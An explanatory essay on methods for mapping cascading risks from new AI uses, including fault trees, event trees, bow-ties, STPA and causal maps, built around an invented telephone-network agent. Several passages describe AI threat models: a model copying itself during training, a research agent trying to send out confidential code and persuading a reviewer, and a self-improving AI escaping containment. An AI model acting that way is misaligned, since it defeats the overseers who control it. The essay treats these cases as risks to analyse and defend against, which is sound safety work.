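# Mapping cascading risks from new uses of AI

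## What a cascading risk is and why new AI uses lack failure records

A cascading risk is the risk that a failure in one system will cause failures in others that depend on it. A power cut is the standard example, because water treatment, hospitals, transport and telephones all need electricity. Engineers and disaster planners have mapped these chains of failures for decades to predict how a small fault could lead to serious harm and how likely that is. AI researchers have now begun doing the same for systems so new that hardly anyone has seen them fail.

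Part of the demand for risk modeling comes from regulation. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act requires companies that sign it to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define that phrase and that researchers have not agreed on its meaning. Nuclear power and aerospace are the natural fields to borrow methods from, but analysts in those industries could list in advance how a machine might fail, and its parts often had years of service behind them.

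### From hazard to harm

The Australian fires of around 2020 cut off the electricity supply, and banking, petrol distribution and the mobile phone network failed with it. Without phones, even people with fuel in their cars did not know which way to drive. PreventionWeb's *Systemic risk*, a page from the UN's disaster-risk office, illustrates cascading risk with this account, which Mark Howden, an author for the UN's climate panel, gave in 2022.

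Analysts call the dry forest in this story a hazard, which is a source of possible harm. With AI, the hazard is some capability, defect or tendency of a system. The initiating event is the first thing that goes wrong. A link is one claimed step of cause and effect, for example from the loss of power to the closed petrol stations. Links joined end to end make a path, and risk analysts are interested in paths that end in a harm, meaning damage to something people value, such as their health or livelihood. A cascade is a sequence in which the failure of one system causes failures in others. The fire does direct damage when it burns down a house, but the cascade begins when a bank the fire never reached stops paying out because the power is off.

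Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, distinguish hazard from risk using the example of an ocean. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. They argue that adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero.

The word "claimed" in the definition of a link matters because some links have much stronger evidence than others. *Common cascade risk models and how to build them* (Hill, Gibson and Pickford, 2023) reproduces an example from a British parliamentary briefing. In 2010 heat, drought and wildfires destroyed 17% of the wheat harvest in western Russia. Russia banned wheat exports, international prices jumped, food-bank use rose in the UK, and poverty and unrest grew in countries including Egypt and Tunisia. The briefing ends the chain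 at the Arab Spring of 2011 and describes these events as one of many factors that contributed to it. Anyone can check the harvest loss. The export ban was a decision that another government might not have made, and the link to the Arab Spring is an interpretation that historians could dispute.

Authors use "cascade" to mean different things. *Handbook of Multi-hazard, Multi-Risk Definitions and Concepts* (Gill, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cascading hazards from cascading impacts. An earthquake that triggers a landslide, which then triggers a flood, is a cascading hazard. Cascading impacts run through human systems and can start with a technological or human failure. By these definitions, cascades that start with an AI system are cascading impacts.

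Compound risk arises when two or more hazards strike at once, whether or not one caused the other. Countries in South and South-East Asia faced droughts, floods and cyclones during the COVID-19 pandemic, and lockdowns and travel restrictions made it harder to prepare for these disasters and recover from them. Systemic risk is a threat to the working of a whole system, such as a country's power supply. A cascade can cause a failure on that scale, but many stop well short of it. Sources draw the boundaries between these terms differently. PreventionWeb treats cascading and compound risks as elements of systemic risk, while Gill and colleagues define systemic risk by the interactions between a system's parts. *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks* (Pescaroli and Alexander, 2018) warned scholars and practitioners against using these terms superficially or ambiguously.

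### An AI agent on a telephone network

In an invented example, a telephone company lets an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software) change its network settings. The agent occasionally issues a harmful change. Two automatic checks inspect each change before it takes effect. If both miss a harmful one, it reaches the network and may cause an outage of more than a day, which may in turn disrupt hospital care. The numbers in this example are also invented and are not based on any real company or AI system.

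| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent issues a harmful change in the course of a year | 0.3 |
| The first check misses a harmful change | 0.1 |
| The second check misses a harmful change | 0.1 |
| A harmful change that both checks miss causes an outage of more than a day | 0.2 |
| An outage of more than a day disrupts hospital care | 0.5 |

The hazard is the agent's tendency to issue bad settings, the initiating event is the harmful change, and the harm is the disrupted care. Every number after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, the 0.5 applies only once a long outage has occurred. The table doesn't show whether the two checks tend to miss the same changes.

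### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick build their definition of risk from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer to "what can go wrong" is a scenario, *s*, which has a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the telephone company, one triplet would describe the path that runs all the way to the hospital. Another might describe a bad change that gets past both checks but only slows some calls. Kaplan and Garrick reject the popular formula of probability times consequence because it can give a rare catastrophe the same value as a frequent nuisance. They prefer to order the scenarios by damage and plot, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. The risk is then the whole curve, since its average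 leaves out most of what a decision-maker would want to know.

The *p* in a triplet can mean either a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is how often an event occurs over repeated trials. A degree of belief is a number that expresses how confident a person is, given what that person knows. Kaplan and Garrick use the word "probability" only for degrees of belief, and they define its scale with a physical example. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence anyone would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. On this view, probabilities are meant for situations where data is scarce, though people still dispute whether that holds for events without any precedent.

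Their fuller definition uses both ideas. Nobody knows the true frequency of a scenario, so the analyst replaces the single number pᵢ with a curve that spreads belief over the possible frequencies. An engineer might be 90% confident that long outages happen less than once in twenty years but still allow some chance that they happen more often, and the definition includes that uncertainty in the risk.

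Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, worried less about the scenarios it listed than about the ones nobody had thought of. Any list of scenarios is open to this objection. Kaplan and Garrick accept it and add a row to the list for everything else, then ask what probability that row should have. Analysts always have one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the row has happened yet, since they would have listed it by name if it had. This evidence gets stronger with operating experience, so a large fleet of reactors with many years of operation provides some, while an AI agent in its first month of service provides almost none.

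### Why nobody can count the failures

Estimating how often a system fails requires the number of failures and the operating time over which they occurred, as in Kaplan and Garrick's example of a turbine that has tripped *k* times in *T* years. New uses of AI lack reliable figures for either.

Operating time is short because few organisations have yet given an AI agent control of anything like a telephone network, and those that have did so recently. A short record without failures proves little, because a failure that happens once in ten operating years on average has more than a one-in-three chance of not appearing in any given ten. Developers also replace their models within months, and each new model the company installs starts with no operating record.

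The count of failures is also unreliable. A company has little reason to publicise a bad change that it caught or quietly reversed, so an analyst who finds no reported outages cannot tell whether there were no failures or they just went unreported. The company itself may also miss some failures. Jackson and colleagues note that large language models, the text-generating systems on which most current AI agents run, can fail in ways that mask the error in their output. A plausible but wrong setting could then be logged as a success. Incident databases can still help analysts check a map for missing paths.

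Harm depends on who uses the system and where, so a failure rate averaged over all of a model's customers may not describe any of them. The same bad setting might be a nuisance in a city where people can switch to a rival network, but cut off a rural hospital that has only one. Jackson and colleagues see this dependence on context as the main difference from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system can fail. General-purpose AI is used in open-ended settings, so nobody can list all the ways it can fail.

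The lack of failure records is a serious problem, judging by how people study cascades in other fields. Hill and colleagues review thirteen studies of cascades from natural hazards. Eight of them work mainly from records of past events, three from simulation and two from interviews with experts. Analysts of a new AI use lack records of past failures, so they have to rely on simulation and expert judgement.

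### What an older model's record is worth

The record of a model's predecessor still counts for something. Kaplan and Garrick faced a similar problem with turbines: how often will one trip at a particular plant that has little history of its own? They draw on general knowledge of the design, on the plant's own record, and on the records of other plants that they judge to be similar. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines them:

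p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

Here φ is the unknown frequency of trips and E is the plant's own record. p(φ) is what the analyst believes about φ before looking at that record, based on general knowledge and the similar plants. p(E | φ) is the probability of seeing that record if φ were the true frequency, and p(E) only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. When the plant's own record contains little data, the result stays close to the starting belief, and its accuracy depends almost entirely on how similar the other plants are.

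An older AI model can serve as the similar plant, although two models are less alike than two turbines. Some links in the telephone example barely involve the model. How the network reacts to a given bad setting depends on the network, and how a hospital copes without telephones depends on the hospital, so outages under the old model are good evidence about those links under the new one. The old agent's rate of harmful changes is weaker evidence about the new agent's rate. An analyst who has observed several successive models can at least see how much the rate changes from one to the next, much as Kaplan and Garrick propose to estimate the spread between plants before turning to a single plant. An analyst with data on only one earlier model can't estimate that variation.

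The record of the two checks depends on the model, even though the checks look like part of the network. It shows how often they missed the old model's mistakes. If a new model makes fewer but subtler mistakes, the same checks could miss a larger share of them. The old record also cannot include failures that the old model was too limited to cause, or failures that arise because the company trusts the better model and gives it more of the network to run.

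### Three tiers of method

The analyst also has to decide how far to trace the consequences of a failure. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* (Logan, Rachunok and colleagues, 2026) sorts risk assessment methods into three tiers by the consequences they can assess, and illustrates the tiers with the example of a tsunami that damages bridges on a coastal highway.

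A Tier 1 method must represent the direct, local effects of an event. For the tsunami, that means which bridges are within its reach, how much force they can withstand and what they would cost to replace. A Tier 2 method must also represent the dependencies between systems and how a disruption spreads from one to the next. For example, the damaged bridges cut the road to an inland hospital, so patients arrive late even though the hospital itself was not flooded. Such a path can branch and have many steps, as long as the analyst can trace each consequence back to the initiating event.

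A Tier 3 method must also represent feedback loops (paths that return to their starting point), damage that grows out of proportion to its cause, and changes in the structure of the system itself. Suppose one of the bridges also carries power lines. Its loss cuts the electricity to the depots that supply the repair crews, so the repairs take longer and the hospital stays out of reach. Methods that only follow the chain forward miss this effect, but simulations can capture it if they include the loop or model how the crews adapt.

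The tiers rank methods of analysis, and the same tsunami appears in all three. Methods with the same name can fall in different tiers. A network model, for example, can belong to any of them, depending on what the analyst builds into it. Logan and colleagues judge that methods used in practice rarely get beyond Tier 1 or a basic form of Tier 2.

They also criticize the foundations, arguing that Kaplan and Garrick's framing assumes a bounded system, consequences that an analyst can trace and uncertainties that an analyst can quantify. They would also ask, among other questions, over what period the harm unfolds, how people's interventions might change the system, and for whom the outcome matters. This seems a stronger criticism of how analysts use the definition than of the definition itself. A set of triplets can include a scenario with a loop or an unexpected human response, but analysts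 cannot reliably list such scenarios and put numbers on them.

The telephone case, as described in the table, needs only a Tier 2 method because it has a single path that runs forward from a bad setting to a hospital. It would need a Tier 3 method if the company's engineers relied on the same network to reach one another, because the outage would then slow its own repair.

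## Fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams

When a path has no feedback loops, as in the telephone example, engineers usually draw it as a tree. They can work back from the harm to its causes, or forward from the initiating event to its consequences.

### Fishbone diagrams

A fishbone diagram works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. A team writes the event at the head of the fish and draws a bone for each broad kind of cause, such as equipment, people, working methods or management. Under each bone, the team asks why the event might happen, then asks why again of each answer until the answers no longer help. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) gives the example of a failed aircraft tyre. One cause under equipment is mismatched tyres, which result from replacing an old tyre with a newer version.

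A fishbone diagram is quick to make, and its categories help a team find less obvious causes. A team that asked why the telephone network might go down would soon think of the agent and its two checks, but under management it might also notice that no engineer is on duty at night to undo a bad change. If the team leaves out a category, it will probably miss the causes that belong there. The diagram also doesn't show whether a cause is enough on its own or does harm only in combination with others.

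### Fault trees

A fault tree adds that information. The analyst starts with one precisely defined unwanted event, the top event, and lists its immediate causes. The analyst joins these with an AND gate if the top event needs all of them, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until they reach events simple enough to have data or a reasonable estimate. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) illustrates the AND gate with two open valves side by side in a pipe, where the flow stops only if both close. If the valves sat one behind the other, closing either would stop the flow, so the analyst would use an OR gate.

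Events are independent when the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the others. For independent events each gate has a simple formula:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula is one minus the probability that none of the events happens. In the telephone example, each check misses a harmful change with probability 0.1. Both miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and at least one misses it with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.2, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases where both miss.

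This small fault tree for the telephone company adds a technician who can bypass the checks and change settings by hand, and it splits the second check's failures into two kinds.

- A harmful setting takes effect (OR)
  - A technician enters it by hand (H)
  - A harmful change from the agent gets through (AND)
    - The agent issues the change (A)
    - The first check misses it (C)
    - The second check misses it (OR)
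      - The second check is offline (D)
      - The second check has no rule against the setting (N)

A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one failure would leave a combination that isn't enough. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst works down from the top event, listing the failures that would cause it. An OR gate splits the list into a separate list for each input, and an AND gate adds all its inputs to the same list. The tree above has three minimal cut sets: {H}, {A, C, D} and {A, C, N}. {A, C, D, N} would also cause the top event, but it isn't minimal because {A, C, D} is enough without N.

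*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using minimal cut sets to decide which failures to quantify and fix first. Here, the technician's mistake is the only event that can cause the top event by itself. If such a mistake has a probability of 0.01 a year, it is more likely than the agent's whole branch, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003. The OR formula gives a probability of about 0.013 for the top event. A third check on the agent could remove at most 0.003 of that, so the company would do better to check the technician's changes.

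### Event trees

An event tree runs the other way. The analyst starts with an initiating event and lists, in order, the safeguards and conditions that affect what happens next. At each one the tree splits in two, according to whether the safeguard holds or fails. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path. Without the technician, the telephone example gives five outcomes:

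| Outcome | Calculation | Probability in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first check catches the change | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| The first check misses it and the second catches it | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.027 |
| Both checks miss it, but no long outage follows | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.0024 |
| A long outage follows, but hospital care continues | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| A long outage follows and disrupts hospital care | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.0003 |

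The five probabilities add up to 0.3, the probability of the initiating event, as they should. The last row is the path from the agent to the hospital, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0003 a year, or about once in 3,300 years. Without the second check, that probability would be ten times as high.

Analysts often use the two kinds of tree together. Touzet and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which an event tree sets out the sequence of events and a separate fault tree supplies the failure probability of each safeguard. For example, the branch for the second check in the fault tree above could supply that check's failure probability of 0.1.

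### What the multiplication assumes

The figure of 0.0003 depends on more than the five numbers that go into it.

- The checks fail independently. The second check must miss only one in ten of the changes that the first has already missed, which would be false if both had the same blind spot.
- The later probabilities fit the cases that reach them. Changes that get past two checks may be unusual. If they do more damage than an average bad setting, 0.2 is too low.
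- The agent issues at most one harmful change a year. A second one would have its own chance of getting through.
- Every event either happens or doesn't. An outage of 23 hours counts as no long outage at all. Lewis and colleagues point out that real valves can leak and that fires can be large or small, so a two-way branch is only a rough model of them.
- People do nothing that the tree leaves out. An engineer might notice the problem and improvise a fix, or make it worse.
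- The probabilities stay the same all year. If the company installs a new model in June, the first three may change.
- The sequence runs in one direction, so the outage doesn't slow its own repair.
- The inputs are exact. A range for each one would give a range for the answer.

The result also covers only one path, leaving out shorter outages, harm to anyone other than hospital patients, and every other way the network could fail. Some of these simplifications make the estimate too low and others make it too high, so nobody can call it cautious without examining each one.

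### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree around one central event, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team adds preventive controls between the causes and the event, meant to stop it from happening, and reactive controls between the event and its consequences, meant to limit the damage. For the telephone company, the central event could be a harmful setting taking effect. The two checks would go on the left, and the hospital's emergency radios and a tool that restores the last working settings would go on the right. Fuller versions also include escalation factors, which are conditions that weaken a control, such as staff no longer updating the rules that the checks apply.

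Koessler and Schuett sketch a bow-tie for an AI model that copies itself during or just after training. The preventive controls include limits on what the model and the people working with it can access. The reactive controls also include access limits, along with automatic detection of copies and a response plan. If the limits on both sides depend on the same equipment or staff, one failure would weaken both, and a simple bow-tie wouldn't show this. Koessler and Schuett recommend the method because it is easy to use and draws attention to controls, but warn that it leaves out interactions between causes, consequences and controls.

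### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. An official study in 1957 had estimated how bad a reactor accident could be, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate how likely one was. No commercial reactor had ever suffered a core melt, so the WASH-1400 team broke the reactor down into subsystems, found or estimated a failure probability for each, and used the trees to combine these probabilities. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, was persuaded by the plan but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

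The study was so controversial that in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a seven-member panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound, although one member doubted that it could show with high confidence that a core melt was very unlikely. They couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that it had greatly understated its uncertainty. They considered the margin of error on its final result, a factor of five, too small but had no time to work out a better figure. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

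The panel's most striking example concerns three neighbouring control rods, which help shut a reactor down. A single rod failed with a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The probability that all three would fail was 10⁻¹² if they failed independently, and 10⁻⁶ if all three failed in one of every hundred cases where one did. The study's team took the square root of the product of these two figures, which gave 10⁻⁹. The panel wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given roughly 10⁻⁶, hundreds of times as high, and the team had no engineering reason to prefer one kind of average to the other.

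Defenders of the study disputed some of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, which would mean that reactors were safer than the study claimed. But it agreed with the critics that the study was too confident in its estimates, and found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

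The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted much of the criticism. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the Commission as saying that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Analysts kept using the trees, partly because they were useful for comparing one kind of accident with another. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. Six months after their report, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

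The panel had also found the study's calculations almost impossible to follow and criticized its peer review. In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft study of five plants to update WASH-1400 and asked for a peer review of the methods and conclusions. Today the commission combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement when it regulates.

The panel's advice for cases with little data applies well to new uses of AI. Analysts can still use the trees to discover how an accident might unfold, but they should state the limits of their knowledge and give upper and lower bounds where they can't justify a single figure. Lewis and colleagues accepted expert opinion as an input for individual steps if the experts had experience with that kind of event, and urged extra caution where nobody had such experience. Like Kaplan and Garrick, they accepted that the list of possible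 accidents is never complete, and asked analysts to give good reasons for thinking that what they left out is small.

### ASI-PATH, a fault tree from 2016

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early fault tree for a catastrophe caused by AI. The model, ASI-PATH, is now mainly of historical interest because it predates today's language models and covers only one scenario, in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, gains the power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe.

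The tree has six conditions near the top, joined by AND gates. It must be possible for an AI to reach such a level by improving itself, someone must build the first version, and attempts to contain it must fail. Attempts to give it safe goals must also fail, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing must deter it from acting. In this model, preventing any one of the six would prevent the catastrophe. Many of the lower gates are OR gates. Containment, for example, can fail in any of several ways. Some branches also include a box for possibilities that Barrett and Baum had not identified.

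They assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values highly uncertain. In two places they didn't know which gate to use and drew one labelled "AND/OR?". One of these gates combines failure of the safety measures that developers build in before the AI starts to improve itself with failure of the measures developers take during self-improvement. The gate is an AND if either kind of measure is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, because both must then fail before the goals become unsafe. It is an OR if the AI needs both kinds, because the failure of either is then enough.

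Suppose the two kinds of measure fail independently, each with probability 0.1. The combined probability of failure is then 0.01 with an AND gate and 0.19 with an OR gate. Better estimates of the two inputs wouldn't show which gate is right, because the uncertainty is about how the system works. Barrett and Baum suggest calculating the result with each gate and perhaps assigning a probability to each version.

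### When every part works

Harm is harder to show in a tree when nothing has broken. Suppose two masts cover the same district, and the telephone company lets the agent switch one off at night to save power if the other can carry its calls. The agent switches off the first mast after the checks confirm that the second can take over. A minute later, the checks confirm that the first can take over from the second, because they rely on a status record that updates every five minutes and still lists the first as working. The agent switches off the second mast, and the district loses phone service. The agent followed its instructions, the checks applied their rules correctly, and the record updated on schedule.

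Either change would have been safe without the other. The checks did what their specification required, and testing each one separately would have found no fault. An analyst who thought of this sequence could add it to the tree, and Lewis and colleagues argue that trees can in principle represent any sequence of events. But an analyst who builds a tree by asking which parts might fail has no particular reason to consider two correct decisions made a minute apart. Koessler and Schuett also criticize fault trees and event trees for reducing a risk to yes-or-no events in straight chains, which they think is too simple for catastrophic risks from AI.

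### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to find such cases. It treats safety as a control problem, in which the people and software in charge of a process have to keep it within safe limits. They can fail to do so even when all the equipment works. The analysis has four stages.

1. The analyst defines the system, the losses to avoid and the hazards. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, which is narrower than a source of possible harm. One hazard for the telephone company is a district without a working mast. Turning it around gives a constraint, which is that every district must always have a working mast.
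2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. These are the unsafe control actions.
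4. The analyst works out why each of them might happen. The results are called loss scenarios.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) divides an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the command, how it is unsafe, the context and the hazard. In the example, the agent gives a command to switch off a mast while the only other mast is already off, which leaves the district without a signal. The context matters most in this case, since the same command is harmless on other nights. When the analyst looks for reasons the agent might give the command in that context, the delay in the status record is an obvious candidate.

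Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to send confidential code outside. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for this situation. Mylius examined four unsafe control actions in detail. One resulted from an ordinary software bug. In another, the security team detects an attempt to take code but delays shutting the agent down, because the company wants its research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist. In a third, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work. This requires both a way for the agent to influence the reviewer and a reviewer who is open to persuasion.

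The gaps that Mylius found are weak evidence that STPA is better than its rivals, because the original safety case was a sketch that its creators never meant to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends a trial at an AI company because this analysis used a published scenario instead of a real system. Mylius also cites some practical evidence from outside AI, a pilot at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google estimated that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

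STPA also makes it easier to notice when safeguards no longer suit the system they protect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the capabilities and autonomy of the AI model in use. The telephone company could violate this constraint by installing a more capable agent but keeping the old checks. In an event tree, the analyst could easily carry over the old 0.1 for each check without noticing the problem.

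Unlike an event tree, STPA does not produce probabilities. Mylius considers this acceptable when data is scarce and the possible harm is severe. But a company deciding whether another check is worth its cost needs some idea of how much the check would reduce the risk. It could use STPA to find the problem with the two masts and add that sequence to its event tree, but would still have to estimate how often the agent would switch off both masts within five minutes.

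## Causal maps drawn by groups of experts

A fault tree ends in one top event, and an event tree starts from one initiating event. Many cascades don't fit either shape. Suppose a storm cuts power to some of the telephone company's masts in the same week that the agent issues a harmful change. The storm also injures people, so the hospital has more patients than usual when its phones fail. Shops can't take card payments without the network, which makes it harder to buy fuel or medicine. The company's engineers call one another on the same network, so the outage also slows the repair.

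A causal map can show all of this in one diagram. It consists of events or conditions joined by arrows, which can run from any item to any other. The map can therefore have several starting points, such as the storm and the agent, paths that cross from telecoms into banking and health care, and feedback loops. An analyst could add the storm to a tree by copying it into every branch it affects, but a tree can't show feedback loops because its branches never lead back to an earlier event.

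### Signs and feedback loops

A causal loop diagram is a causal map in which every arrow has a sign. Its items are quantities that can rise or fall, so "outage" becomes "length of the outage". A plus sign means that a rise in the first quantity makes the second higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall makes it lower. A minus sign means that a rise in the first makes the second lower, and a fall makes it higher. The signs don't show whether a change is good or bad.

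To classify a loop, the analyst supposes that one quantity rises and follows the arrows around the loop, reversing the direction of change at every minus sign. The loop is reinforcing if the starting quantity then rises further, and balancing if it falls. The analyst can instead count the minus signs, since a loop with an even number (including zero) is reinforcing and one with an odd number is balancing.

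| Loop | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the outage →(−) contact between engineers →(+) speed of repair →(−) length of the outage | 2 | Reinforcing |
| Harmful changes that reach the network →(+) engineers' scrutiny of the agent →(−) harmful changes that reach the network | 1 | Balancing |
| Share of the network that the agent runs →(−) engineers' practice at doing the work by hand →(−) dependence on the agent →(+) share of the network that the agent runs | 2 | Reinforcing |

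The signs don't show how fast or how strong a loop is. The loop through the engineers' phones could cause harm within an afternoon, while the one through their lost practice might take years. A reinforcing loop can also fade out. If each lost hour adds only twenty minutes to the repair, the extra delays shrink with every round.

The group can't always give an arrow a single sign. For example, more alarms about the agent might make engineers check its work more carefully, until there are so many that nobody reads them. The group can split this arrow into two paths, a positive one through the engineers' concern and a negative one through their fatigue, but the diagram still won't show which path is stronger at a given number of alarms.

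### A mapping workshop

The group first sets a boundary for the map. For the telephone company, this might be one region, the agent's first year, and harm to anyone who relies on the network. Without a boundary, the map keeps growing, because almost every effect has further effects. But a strict boundary can exclude the paths that matter most, so the group might allow causes and effects outside the region if someone can connect them to something inside it.

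Next, the participants collect events. The group should include people who know the systems at both ends of the likely paths, such as a network engineer, a hospital manager and someone from a payments company. It helps if they write their lists separately before anyone speaks, so that the most senior person doesn't decide what the rest talk about. The group then puts related events together and removes duplicates. This takes some care, because the engineer may use "phones down" to mean the mobile network and the hospital manager may use it to mean the internal switchboard, which can fail at different times.

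Then the group draws the arrows. In *Impact Webs*, a method for mapping disasters, Sparkes, Cotti and colleagues (2025) found it hard to start with feedback loops and easier to start with the direct effects of a few known hazards, with the loops emerging later. For each arrow, someone should explain how the first event causes the second, how long it takes and what evidence there is. If a participant draws an arrow straight from "harmful change" to "patients die", the facilitator should ask what happens in between, because a safeguard could often go at one of the missing steps.

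If the participants drew separate maps, the group has to merge them. One way is to match items that mean the same thing and keep every arrow, noting who drew it. The merged map can contain loops that nobody drew. For example, if the engineer drew an arrow from long outages to poor contact between repair crews, and the crews' manager drew one from poor contact to long outages, the two arrows form a loop. The group should check that both arrows hold in the same circumstances, because the loop isn't real if they describe different kinds of outage.

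The group then looks for loops and for hubs, which are items with many arrows. Koessler and Schuett describe a map of the risks in connecting renewable energy to a local grid, where arrows from missed deadlines, higher energy prices and tenants who didn't sign up all led to higher project costs. A hub like this can be a good place to intervene, but it may also reflect who drew the map. For example, three hospital managers will split hospital care into many items with many arrows, while a banking system that nobody in the group understands may get a single box.

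Finally, the group records its disagreements. If the hospital manager thinks emergency radios would keep care going and a nurse doubts it, the group should keep that arrow on the map, mark it as disputed and give both reasons. Deleting it would make the map look more certain than the group was. Sparkes and colleagues warn that power differences between participants affect such exercises, so apparent agreement may only mean that the nurse stopped objecting.

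Koessler and Schuett recommended causal mapping to AI companies in 2023. They assumed that the companies already drew something similar on whiteboards, and suggested specialised software so that people, perhaps including experts from rival companies, could contribute remotely and anonymously. They thought causal mapping would be especially useful for studying competition between AI companies, which involves many interactions, and for working out how one dangerous capability might enable another. They said its main limit is that an ordinary causal map doesn't show likelihoods. Some variants attach numbers to the arrows.

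### One arrow with two meanings

Two participants can appear to agree because they drew the same arrow, even though they mean different things by it. Suppose both draw an arrow from "engineers lose contact with one another" to "the outage lasts more than a day". The first means that losing contact makes a long outage more likely. The second means that a long outage can happen only if engineers lose contact, because engineers who can talk to one another can fix any fault within a day.

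They may even agree on the overall probability. In the telephone example, a harmful change that gets past both checks causes a long outage with probability 0.2. If such a change cuts the engineers off from one another half the time, both readings can produce that figure:

| | "Makes more likely" | "Is required for" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a long outage if the engineers lose contact | 0.3 | 0.4 |
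| Probability of a long outage if they stay in contact | 0.1 | 0 |
| Overall probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Overall probability if satellite phones keep them in contact | 0.1 | 0 |

The company wants to know whether to buy satellite phones. On the first reading, the phones halve the probability of a long outage, and on the second, they prevent all long outages.

How to read a hub also depends on which of the two meanings the arrows have. If five arrows point to an event and each means "makes more likely", each of the five causes raises the event's probability. If each means "is required for", all five conditions must hold before the event can happen, and removing any one prevents it. Someone who only counted the arrows would find the two events equally worrying. Barrett and Baum faced the same ambiguity with their "AND/OR?" gates, but in a fault tree the analyst must at least choose a gate or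 admit that the choice is open.

If every arrow on a path means "is required for", the last event cannot happen without the first. But if the arrows mean "makes more likely", the first event may not make the last one more likely. For example, the agent may make outages more likely, and outages may make disrupted clinics more likely, but if the agent's outages all happen at night, when the clinics are closed, the agent doesn't disrupt the clinics. Participants can avoid much of this confusion by writing on each arrow what would happen to the second event if the first did not occur.

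### Impact Chains

Limiting what arrows can mean is one way to make them less ambiguous. *Impact Chains* (Pittore, Cocuccioni and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard for drawing maps of climate and disaster risks. Researchers had drawn such maps for years, but often from scratch and in their own styles, and many ended up as pictures in reports that nobody could search or update. The standard has seven types of item: hazards, impacts, exposed people or things, vulnerabilities, protective measures, key risks and underlying drivers. A hazard in this standard can itself be an event, such as a flood. A vulnerability is a condition that makes harm more likely or worse, and an underlying driver is a background trend, such as population growth, that the people using the map can't control.

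There are four types of arrow, each of which can join only certain items.

| Arrow | What it can join | Telephone example |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to | A hazard to another hazard or an impact; an impact to another impact or a key risk | The outage leads to failed card payments |
| Affects | A vulnerability to an impact or another vulnerability; an underlying driver to an exposed item, a vulnerability or another driver | A lack of radios affects the disruption of hospital care |
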